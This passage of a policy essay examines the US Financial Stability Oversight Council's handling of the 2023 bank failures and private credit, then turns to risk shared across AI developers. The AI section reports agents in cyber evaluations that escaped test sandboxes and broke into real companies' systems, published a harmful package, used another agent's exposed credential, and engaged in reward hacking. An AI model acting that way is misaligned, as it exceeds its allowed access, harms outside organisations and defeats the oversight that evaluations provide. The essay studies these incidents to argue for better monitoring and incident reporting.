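By then American banks were failing too, for a reason unrelated to swaps. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of equity, and keeps 40 of the assets in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year. If market rates rise to 5.5%, the bonds lose about 30% of their value, or 12, which is more than the bank's equity. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. But if enough depositors withdraw their money, the bank has to sell the bonds and record the loss.

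The Fed raised rates nine times between March 2022 and March 2023, by a total of 4.75 percentage points. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. About 94% of its deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on the morning of March 10, when regulators closed the bank.

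| Bank | Failed in 2023 | Assets at end of 2022 | What happened to large depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 10 | $209 billion | Protected under the systemic risk exception |
| Signature Bank | March 12 | $110 billion | Protected under the systemic risk exception |
| First Republic Bank | May 1 | $213 billion | Protected when JPMorgan Chase bought the bank |

The FDIC normally has to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund the least, which can leave large depositors with losses. The systemic risk exception lets it depart from that rule when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board have to recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary makes the decision after consulting the president. On March 12 they used it to protect every depositor at SVB and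 Signature. The FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks. The same day the Fed, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, offered banks loans against their bonds at face value so they wouldn't have to sell the bonds at a loss.

The council has no role in either procedure. Its committees and members met several times between March 12 and April 5 to discuss interest rate risk, according to GAO's 2023 review of the council. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC all sit on the council, so the meetings could keep the other regulators informed, but the three agencies made the decisions.

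Congress had also loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size. The Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion of assets. A May 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion. It let the Fed apply the standards to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose lighter versions for most of them. The Fed's review of the failure, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that under the older rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022.

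That shortfall might have forced the bank to act sooner, but the older rules wouldn't have covered a run this large. A stress test might not have caught the problem either, because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. Castellano compares SVB, where investigators blamed looser rules, with Credit Suisse, where the Swiss central bank found that strict requirements had added to the trouble. He concludes that tightening and loosening rules can be equally harmful if they ignore how the whole system behaves.

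### Twelve meetings about interest rates

The council's staff told GAO that its members and committees discussed interest rate risk at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. In its 2021 annual report, the council had told regulators to make sure firms were alert to higher rates. In its 2022 report, it said supervisors should "ensure that banks maintain adequate capital and liquidity" and manage their interest rate risk soundly. The Congressional Research Service found a box on interest rate risk on page 38 of that report, but it found no public action by regulators before the banks failed.

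The council's critics draw different lessons from this. Hulse (2024), in *Statement of Bill Hulse*, testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, points out that interest rates and concentrated deposits were far from the top of the council's list. Its four priorities for 2022 were nonbank finance, climate change, the Treasury market and digital assets. He argues that a council that sees threats nearly everywhere will miss the important ones. Bessent has since made a similar argument for shorter lists. But a list of only those four priorities would have left out interest rates, so shortening it helps only if the council ranks the dangers correctly.

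GAO examined 164 recommendations in six risk areas from the council's annual reports for 2015 to 2022. The council didn't name anyone to carry out 90 of them (55%), and it gave a date or timeline for only 12. Nearly half of the actions it asked for were "assess", "monitor", "coordinate", "consider" or close synonyms. The council's staff replied that the agencies help write the recommendations and know which ones apply to them. If so, an agency can also help write recommendations that require nothing of it beyond what it already does.

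The Fed's supervisors had seen the danger at SVB itself, where 31 of their warnings were still open when it failed. So the main problem in the bank failures was that people saw the risk but didn't act on it in time. The council's power to designate companies didn't apply because it covers only nonbanks. The council could have recommended tougher standards to the Fed and the other banking regulators under section 120, but never did.

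This bears on the old argument about whether officials before 2008 lacked the duty to watch the whole system or the will to act. In 2022 officials had that duty and met about the risk roughly every three weeks, but they still didn't act quickly enough. That supports those who doubted that a new mandate would change much. Archegos supports the other side, because agencies missed a danger that each saw only in part.

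### Does the council need more power?

Hulse denies that 2020 or 2023 showed any lack of authority at the council or the banking regulators. GAO has argued since 2016 that the council's powers don't match its job. In its review of the regulatory structure that year, GAO found that the council can designate companies but can only recommend action on broader risks, even when its members broadly agree. GAO asked Congress to consider changing the council's powers, its mission, or the missions of the agencies. Under the second option, Congress could give the council a smaller job that it has the means to do.

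By February 2025 nobody in Congress had introduced a bill to do any of this. The House has since moved in the opposite direction, passing the Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act by a large margin in February, according to *Establishing Certainty in Financial Regulations* by ICI, the fund industry's trade group. The bill would require the council to consider whether any other action could deal with a risk before it designates a company.

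The shocks mostly support Hulse. In 2020 and 2023 the agencies that could act had seats on the council. Even if the council had been able to give binding orders in 2022, a majority would still have had to decide that interest rates were urgent, and the banking regulators in that majority would have been the same people who were moving slowly at their own agencies. GAO's argument is stronger where an agency's head wants to act and can't, as when three SEC commissioners blocked the reform of money market funds.

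GAO also thinks the structure beneath the council is part of the problem. The Dodd-Frank Act left the division of work between agencies largely as it was. Several agencies still examine banks, sometimes reaching different conclusions about the same kind of risk, and two regulate closely related derivatives. People GAO spoke to said this structure had contributed to growth and stability. But GAO's *High Risk Series* still listed the modernisation of financial regulation as a high-risk area in 2025, sixteen years after first listing it. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the Fed had carried out none of the five recommendations GAO had singled out in May 2025, which covered areas including stronger bank supervision.

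The council could improve without a new law if it learned from its mistakes. GAO found that it had done only three partial reviews of its own work since 2013, and recommended that it regularly review everything it does. The Treasury partly agreed, but GAO still counted the recommendation as open in March 2026. Officials had told GAO that the council usually reviews its processes when a new chair arrives, and cited Bessent's changes as examples. Such a review will tend to compare the council's work with the new chair's priorities, whereas GAO wanted to know whether the work had any effect, for instance whether anybody followed up on the warnings about interest rates.

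Outside auditors do part of this. On July 30, 2026, CIGFO, which is made up of the financial agencies' inspectors general, sent Bessent its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). But auditors choose one subject at a time, and the council still has to decide what to change.

### Reformers, critics and defenders

Reformers on the left think the council has the right job but doesn't do it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that the Dodd-Frank Act's aims are unmet because private funds now hold more assets than all commercial banks, and nonbanks make two-thirds of mortgages, "with almost no federal oversight". Together with Americans for Financial Reform and the Sierra Club, it opposes the proposed limits on designation. The comparison with banks exaggerates the danger somewhat, since much of what private funds hold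 belongs to investors who can't withdraw at short notice. But it shows how much of finance now lies outside the rules Congress wrote for banks.

Other reformers care more about who does the research. In 2015 the Volcker Alliance, a group founded by the former Fed chair Paul Volcker, proposed taking the OFR out of the Treasury. Researchers who didn't answer to the Treasury Secretary could keep working on hedge fund borrowing through a change of administration. Legal protection isn't enough to ensure that continuity. The OFR's director has a six-year term and sole discretion over the office's work, but no director has served a full term.

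Some conservative critics think the council's main power does harm. Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has long argued that designating a company leads investors to believe the government considers it too important to fail. In his view, they will then lend to it at lower rates, and it will take business from smaller rivals. A company with $1 trillion of assets, 25 times its equity, has $960 billion of debt, so it would save $960 million a year if lenders charged it 0.1 percentage points less.

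Gerety answers with an argument made by two former chairs of the council and two of the Fed. They argue that investors will expect a rescue of any company whose failure would obviously hurt everyone, whether or not the council has named it, and that supervision and capital requirements remove part of the advantage this expectation gives the company. The record supports Gerety more than Wallison. MetLife and Prudential fought their designations, which suggests that any cheaper borrowing was worth less to them than the cost of the rules. And in 2023 the government protected SVB's large depositors even though nobody had designated the bank and it was not generally considered too big to fail before that weekend.

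But the 2023 rescue supports the critics' wider concern. One of the council's three purposes is to end the expectation of rescues, and anyone with a large deposit at a mid-sized bank now has more reason to expect one. Hulse adds that bank-style rules could make nonbanks more alike. That would increase the danger in the ten-fund example, which came from all the funds following the same strategy.

Defenders credit the council with work that is hard to see. They argue that regulators who meet regularly know whom to call in a crisis and hear about risks outside their own fields. Their best example is probably the move away from LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth trillions of dollars. The council pressed for a replacement for years, and its 2022 report gave firms a clear deadline. The dollar version ended in June 2023 without serious trouble. However, the Fed and British regulators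 had set that deadline and did most of the work.

The Congressional Research Service grants that the council may have kept officials' attention on stability, and notes that it costs little. It adds that the lack of open conflict could mean that the members coordinate well, that they defer to the Treasury, or that presidents appoint people who agree with one another. Members who share one view can act together quickly, but they are also more likely to make the same mistake.

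### What fifteen years without a crisis can prove

Nobody can observe a crisis that the council prevented, and a long period without one is weaker evidence of the council's worth than it looks. Suppose that without a council, the chance of a crisis like 2008 is 5% a year. The chance of fifteen years without a crisis is then 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or 46%. If the council halves the yearly risk to 2.5%, that chance rises to 68%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after fifteen years without a crisis, put the chance that the council halves the risk at only about 60%.

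A calmer period since the council was created wouldn't prove that the council worked, because other reforms could also explain it. Large banks hold more than twice as much high-quality capital, relative to their risks, as they did in early 2009. That increase came from the Fed's stress tests, international capital rules and other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act also moved many derivatives into clearing houses and gave the FDIC a way to wind up large failing firms. Nor was the period entirely calm, since the Fed had to buy $1 trillion of bonds in 2020 to keep the Treasury market working.

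Likewise, the council's small part in the three shocks doesn't show that things would have gone equally well without it. A more useful test is whether a warning led to observable steps, such as an agency collecting data, changing a rule or questioning a bank. By that test, the collection of repo data counts in the council's favour, and the twelve meetings about interest rates count against it.

### Private credit as a test in progress

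Private credit offers a chance to apply that measure before the outcome is known. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial authorities, put the global market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in May 2026. The Business Times' *Global watchdog FSB unveils action plan on private-credit risks* (2026) reports that the board found "significant data challenges" after almost a year of work and made no policy recommendations. Default rates were rising, and some loans relied on ratings from little-known agencies.

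Banks' links to private credit firms are large, but their size is uncertain. The board cited industry estimates, based on 2024 data, that banks had lent or promised these firms between $270 billion and $500 billion. Bloomberg more recently counted $185 billion of outstanding loans from 11 large American banks and $135 billion of exposure at 13 European ones. A 10% loss on these loans would cost the American banks $18.5 billion, which they could easily absorb. The promised loans are more worrying because funds that face withdrawals are likely to draw on their credit lines all at once, increasing the banks' exposure just when they wanted to reduce it.

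Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, has warned of "psychological contagion", in which trouble at some funds makes investors suspicious of all of them. Early signs of strain appeared in March 2026. The Telegraph India's *Private credit worry for Trump as US moves to ease financial regulation* reported that several funds had blocked investors' requests to withdraw their money and that Moody's had cut a fund run by the investment firm KKR to junk status. The council didn't mention private credit in its public session that month. It did discuss the sector privately, according to Ekonomim's *FSOC, banka dışı şirketlerin tanımlanmasına ilişkin kılavuzu görüşe açtı*.

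So the council has seen the risk, though it knows much less about the funds' loans than about the banks' lending to them. Its members have some power over that risk. The SEC can regulate the funds' advisers, and the banking regulators can question how much banks lend to the funds. House members pressed the banking regulators to do so at a hearing on June 4, according to *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks* (Campbell, 2026). Other parts of the problem are outside the members' authority. State regulators oversee the insurers that invest in private credit, and the council's insurance seat is empty. In March the Department of Labor, which has no seat on the council, was preparing a proposal to let ordinary retirement accounts hold such investments.

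The council could also designate a large private credit firm, though the guidance it proposed in March would set a very high bar for doing so, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. In a September 29, 2026 statement published by Newsroom America, the council again described the financial system as resilient and did not mention private credit.

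Waiting may turn out to be right. If the funds' investors absorb the losses slowly, new rules would have cost borrowers money for little benefit. But even if no crisis follows, the council couldn't tell whether it had judged the risk correctly or been lucky, because it doesn't have the loan data. Two days after the council met, Fed governor Lisa Cook said that private credit didn't seem to be adding to systemic risk for now, but that regulators needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The council can ask for that information without a new law, through the power the OFR used to collect repo data. But the Treasury planned to cut the OFR's staff to 72 in fiscal 2026, less than half the number it had when it adopted the repo rule.

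## Risks that arise across AI developers, and who is responsible for them

Like the ten funds, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, work in similar ways, compete for the same customers and hire some of the same suppliers. Cross-developer AI risk is risk that comes from how several developers' systems, suppliers or release decisions interact, and that no developer can remove alone. The definition excludes problems that come from a single company, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice because its developer trained it badly.

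Such risk can arise in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Source of risk | How trouble reaches several developers | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers and evaluators | One firm's mistake affects all its customers | Observed at four developers |
| Similar models | Several models make the same mistake | Observed in tests, but large-scale harm is theoretical |
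| Interacting agents | One developer's system acts on what another's has done | Observed once, in a test, but chain reactions are theoretical |
| Competition | Developers test less because a rival may release first | Short tests observed, but the link to competition is mostly inferred |

### One evaluator, four developers

Before releasing a model, developers often pay outside firms to find out what it can do, including whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Suppose four developers each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year. The chance that all four developers are affected is 1 in 160,000. If they all use the same evaluator, it is 1 in 20. Each developer's own risk is 5% in both cases, so none of them could see the difference by examining its own contract. (Sharing also has an advantage, since the chance that anyone is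 affected at all falls from about 19% to 5%.)

All four companies used Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In Irregular's cyber tests, an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) has to break into a simulated company's network and find hidden information. The agents' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access.

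In one scenario, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check for such matches but missed this one. In a small fraction of runs, agents attacked the real company instead of the simulated one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a case like this. Google's model also entered the systems of two other companies, and Meta's model exploited a weakness in an outside service.

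The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that models had entered the systems of three real organisations across six runs. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

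| Developer | How it found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 23–24 | Its own announcement, July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | Its own announcement, August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | A press report, which Meta confirmed in early August |
| Google | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | A press report, which Google confirmed on September 18 |

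Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had revealed on July 21 that its agents had found an unknown flaw, escaped a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. When Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later, it also mentioned related incidents at other developers, according to OpenAI (2026). Google saw no need to tell the public. It argued that its model had stopped by itself and that its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google did notify the authorities.

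Irregular knew by the end of July that the problem affected several customers, but the public learned of the fourth affected customer only seven weeks after the first. The delay affected how people understood the events. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four developers losing control of four models would be alarming news about what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is mainly a supplier-management problem. The two problems need different remedies, and nobody could tell which one had occurred without comparing the cases.

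Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic's three incidents took place in three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as objecting that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The cases had the same evaluator and an open internet connection in common.

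No public body appears to have been responsible for making this comparison, and journalists did much of the work of connecting the cases. Irregular was best placed to do it, but it was investigating its own mistake and its customers were competitors. On August 7 it declined to say whether the problem had affected other customers, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Its later account gave no total. Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google had still not commented. Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review its incidents, but that review would cover only one developer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public register of AI incidents, but its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic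 AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is only an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

Pooling test records could make rare incidents easier to find. Anthropic's six affected runs out of 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that checks 10,000 runs has roughly a 65% chance of finding nothing. If four developers pool 40,000 runs, that chance drops to roughly 18%. But somebody has to read the records, and although Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the incidents until July.

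The case is also milder than a financial crisis because one developer's incident didn't cause the next, whereas each fund that sold made the others' losses worse. Anthropic admits it could have protected itself by checking the test environment's internet connection, but it couldn't have protected the other three developers. As far as anyone knows, no shared evaluator has overlooked the same harmful ability in several models. That would be more dangerous, because the developers might then release them all.

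The incidents interrupted testing at several organizations at once. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, and Irregular paused the affected ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests after an incident of its own. A problem in testing can therefore leave developers and governments knowing less about new models for a while, even if it causes little direct harm.

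### Similar models and shared mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models may share weaknesses. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

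This matters most when people use one model to check another. Suppose a model leaves a security flaw in 10% of the programs it writes, and the second model that checks them misses 10% of flaws in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of programs keep a flaw, but if the models tend to make the same mistakes and the second misses 60% of the flaws the first one leaves, 6% do. A company that bought its two models from different developers might think its rate was 1% when it was 6%.

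In Irregular's tests, models from several developers treated the same real company as part of an exercise. This looks like an example, but the models had all received the same false information about their internet access, and a human tester might have made the same mistake. The models also reacted differently once there were signs that the target was real. Anthropic's oldest model in the incidents carried on, its Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that everything was simulated, and its newest model stopped. Google said its model stopped each time.

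There is better evidence of a common problem called reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI blamed reward hacking for much of what its agents did in the Hugging Face case. He also found technical papers from Chinese developers that describe agents exploiting network access their test environments allowed. None of the papers reports harm to an outside company, but developers choose what to publish. Reward hacking probably comes from training methods that almost all developers now use, so a developer can't avoid it by switching to a rival's methods.

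Nobody has yet documented a large accident caused by several developers' models making the same mistake at the same time.

### Agents that affect one another

The clearest interaction so far occurred in a test that AISI began on July 25, 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. OpenAI reports that its model GPT‑5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI counted 19 events in which agents exceeded their task, two of them involving OpenAI's model. It stopped the tests on July 28 and later said it had found no harm.

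Here one agent used something another had left behind, and the process ended there. The theoretical worry is a loop in which each agent reacts to the other's latest move, as the funds did to falling prices. Simple software already did this in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs for the same biology textbook. One set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Neither rule would have been harmful by itself, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27% with each round of updates, until one copy was priced at more than $23 million.

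In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents created a kind of message board to work together, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Because OpenAI had developed all of the agents, it could in principle have seen the whole exchange. If half of them had belonged to another developer, neither company would have had the full record.

### Competition and shorter tests

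Suppose a month of extra testing would prevent $300 million of expected damage, of which the developer would bear $50 million. If it delays while its rival releases, it avoids that $50 million but loses $100 million in sales, so it releases now. Its rival makes the same calculation. If both had waited, neither would have lost sales to the other, and each would have been $50 million better off.

Developers seem to behave somewhat as this familiar argument predicts. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, down from months. The same month, OpenAI updated its safety framework so it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Irregular says it usually returns evaluation results in 48 to 72 hours, although *The Indian Express* describes tests lasting days or weeks.

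Irregular doesn't say that competition is the reason, and a fast test can still be good if software can run thousands of simulations overnight. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. That suggests they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did too, but endorsing restraint is easy. Nobody has shown that a particular harmful model got through testing because a competitor was about to release one.

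### How far the EU's powers reach

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean something quite different from the risk the council watches. In the Act, it is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their possible effects on health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. That threshold applies to individual models, much as the council's $50 billion test applied to individual companies.

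The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

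For risks between models, the results are mixed:

- **Shared evaluators.** The Commission can question a developer about its tests, but an evaluator like Irregular doesn't have the duties of a developer under the Act. The Act also excludes much research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some of the 2026 incidents may fall outside it.
- **Similar models.** A developer doesn't have to compare its model's errors with those of rivals. The AI Office could do so, because it can get information from all of them.
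- **Interacting agents.** A voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks developers to consider whether their models might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. Each developer does this from its own side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.
- **Competition.** The duties apply to all developers of such models that sell in the EU, which reduces what any of them can gain by skipping safety work. But the Act doesn't set a minimum length for tests.

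The Act therefore gives the EU better information than its definition of "systemic risk" would suggest. If several developers reported similar incidents, the AI Office could see the pattern. But the Office has no explicit duty to look for such patterns, and its orders go to one developer at a time.

### Who is responsible in the United States

Colville notes that no comprehensive federal law requires American developers to publicly disclose incidents like these. The main federal arrangement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though President Trump described it as "morally binding". Most of its commitments check each company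 separately, like the valve tests in Leveson's chemical plant.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's new term for AI. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, sat on the council as head of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Bessent, the council's current chair, is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

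The force comes closest to taking responsibility for the whole field. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that it set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and accountability at its first meeting. The force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says the study covers three subjects, which are cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Risk between developers isn't a separate subject, though it could come up under any of the three.

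Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a recurrence. It responded quickly to one developer, but common reports would make it easier to check whether others had the same problem. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Fed as possible models. It also quotes Democrats' complaints that the force lacks a mandate from Congress. A later president could abolish the force or lose interest in it.

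The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI says CAISI helped improve the security of OpenAI's agents. Because CAISI works with more than one developer, it can notice problems they share, but it can't compel anyone to cooperate. In August the White House and the main developers discussed a separate voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests. According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), the framework would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

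States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports.

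Under California's law, a loss of control generally has to cause death or injury to count as critical, so the law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It probably didn't cover the Irregular incidents either. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also asked for ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies. That could improve testing, but if the companies all chose the same few evaluators, it would also make them more dependent on those evaluators.

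From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents developers report. The summary will be anonymous and combine all developers' reports, so it will be better for counting incidents than for tracing a fault to a common supplier. Still, California may be the first American government with a regular duty to compile such reports. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state.

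### Financial regulators and AI

The council's AI working group, announced in December 2025, looks for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient and watches for risks to that system. The 2026 letter from the chair of the Financial Stability Board also concerns AI's effect on finance. In 2024 the board named two of the dangers described here, dependence on a few suppliers and the chance that similar models make many firms act alike.

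The council's regulators know how to think about risks that arise across many firms, but they are responsible only for what happens to finance. If many banks used the same model to judge loans and it made the same mistake everywhere, the council would have good reason to act. If a shared model failed in hospitals, the council would have good reason to act only if the harm reached the banks. The council also couldn't designate an AI developer for supervision as a nonbank financial company, because such a company must get at least 85% of its revenue from finance or hold at least 85% of its assets there.

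### The case that existing arrangements are enough

Developers and evaluators dealt with the 2026 incidents fairly quickly without any new authority. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records, Anthropic's findings led Irregular to the fault, and Irregular had warned OpenAI by July 29. All of this happened within eight days, which is fast compared with anything the council has done. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring, and was ready to resume most of its tests by October 1.

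Developers can also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Better contracts could help too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that customers be able to find out later whether a faulty setup affected their tests. If each evaluation had left a record of its exact configuration, Irregular could have told all its customers within hours which of their runs to check.

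Finally, existing law already makes breaking into computers illegal and lets victims sue. In August, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face case. Clayton told an interviewer, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to check its suppliers, whether or not an agency requires it to.

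This is a strong case for shared evaluators. Every developer wants its tests to work, so their interests mostly coincide, and each can demand better terms from its supplier. But voluntary sharing did much more to fix the fault than to reveal how far it had spread. Google thought it had no reason to announce its case, and outsiders still don't know the total number of cases. The wider problem also continued after the fix. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents accessed no private data, and there is no sign that the cause was the same.

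Liability depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the developer. If a breach does $1 million of damage but the victim has a 1 in 10 chance of finding out who did it, the developer expects to pay only $100,000. To its credit, Anthropic contacted its victims itself, but the law can't rely on developers to do so. When agents from two developers cause damage together, a court also has to divide the blame, and each company has only part of the record. Suing over a weakness that several models share is harder still, since no developer is at fault for resembling its rivals.

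Developers are least able to coordinate on their own when the risk comes from competition between them. A developer that promises to test for longer gains by breaking the promise if the others keep theirs. An agreement among rivals to delay their products could also violate antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from limiting supply together. Developers can warn one another about a faulty test environment without outside help, but they probably can't hold one another to a slower release schedule unless a government permits it and checks that they comply.

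## What a body responsible for cross-developer AI risk would need

Developers can repair a faulty test environment among themselves, but no American agency is clearly responsible for finding out whether the same fault affects several developers. Under Leveson's four conditions for a controller, a body with that job would need a goal, a way to observe the process, a model of how it works and a means of acting on it. It would also need a legal standard that holds up in court and a staff that outlasts changes of administration, because the council had trouble with both.

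### Choosing the harm to prevent

Congress never defined financial stability, so the council's idea of it has changed with the Treasury Secretary. A new body could have a narrower goal, such as preventing serious harm that reaches several developers' systems through something they share or through one another's actions. Congress would then have to define "serious", perhaps in terms of deaths, dollars or the loss of an essential service.

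Leaving terms like "severe risk" to be defined later causes trouble. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework uses the term in its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability but never defines it. She adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still haven't settled which incidents companies must report.

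The goal should also have a measure attached, such as the share of developers that rely on the same supplier for a safety test, or the number of days between the first known case of a shared fault and a complete list of everyone it affected. The four largest American developers all relied on Irregular, the evaluator behind the 2026 incidents, and outsiders still don't have a complete list of everyone affected.

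Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But a body responsible for all of these subjects could choose its priorities as freely as the council's chair does. Other agencies could take up the subjects that a narrower body leaves out.

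### Seeing across companies

The council's best monitoring tool was the repo data collection, which worked because the OFR could demand data from companies that no other agency was watching. The AI equivalent would be a power to demand records from developers, evaluators, cloud providers and companies that run AI agents. The power should also cover smaller firms, whose applications could pose major risks in areas such as critical infrastructure, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website.

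Incident reports would need a common form that records the model and its version, the evaluator, the exact test setup, what the agent could access and what it did. If every test environment had a code like finance's Legal Entity Identifier, two reports with the same code would be enough to suggest a shared fault.

The reports also have to cover incidents that happen during tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would require reports within 15 days. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began inside a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill therefore might not cover the kind of event that prompted it.

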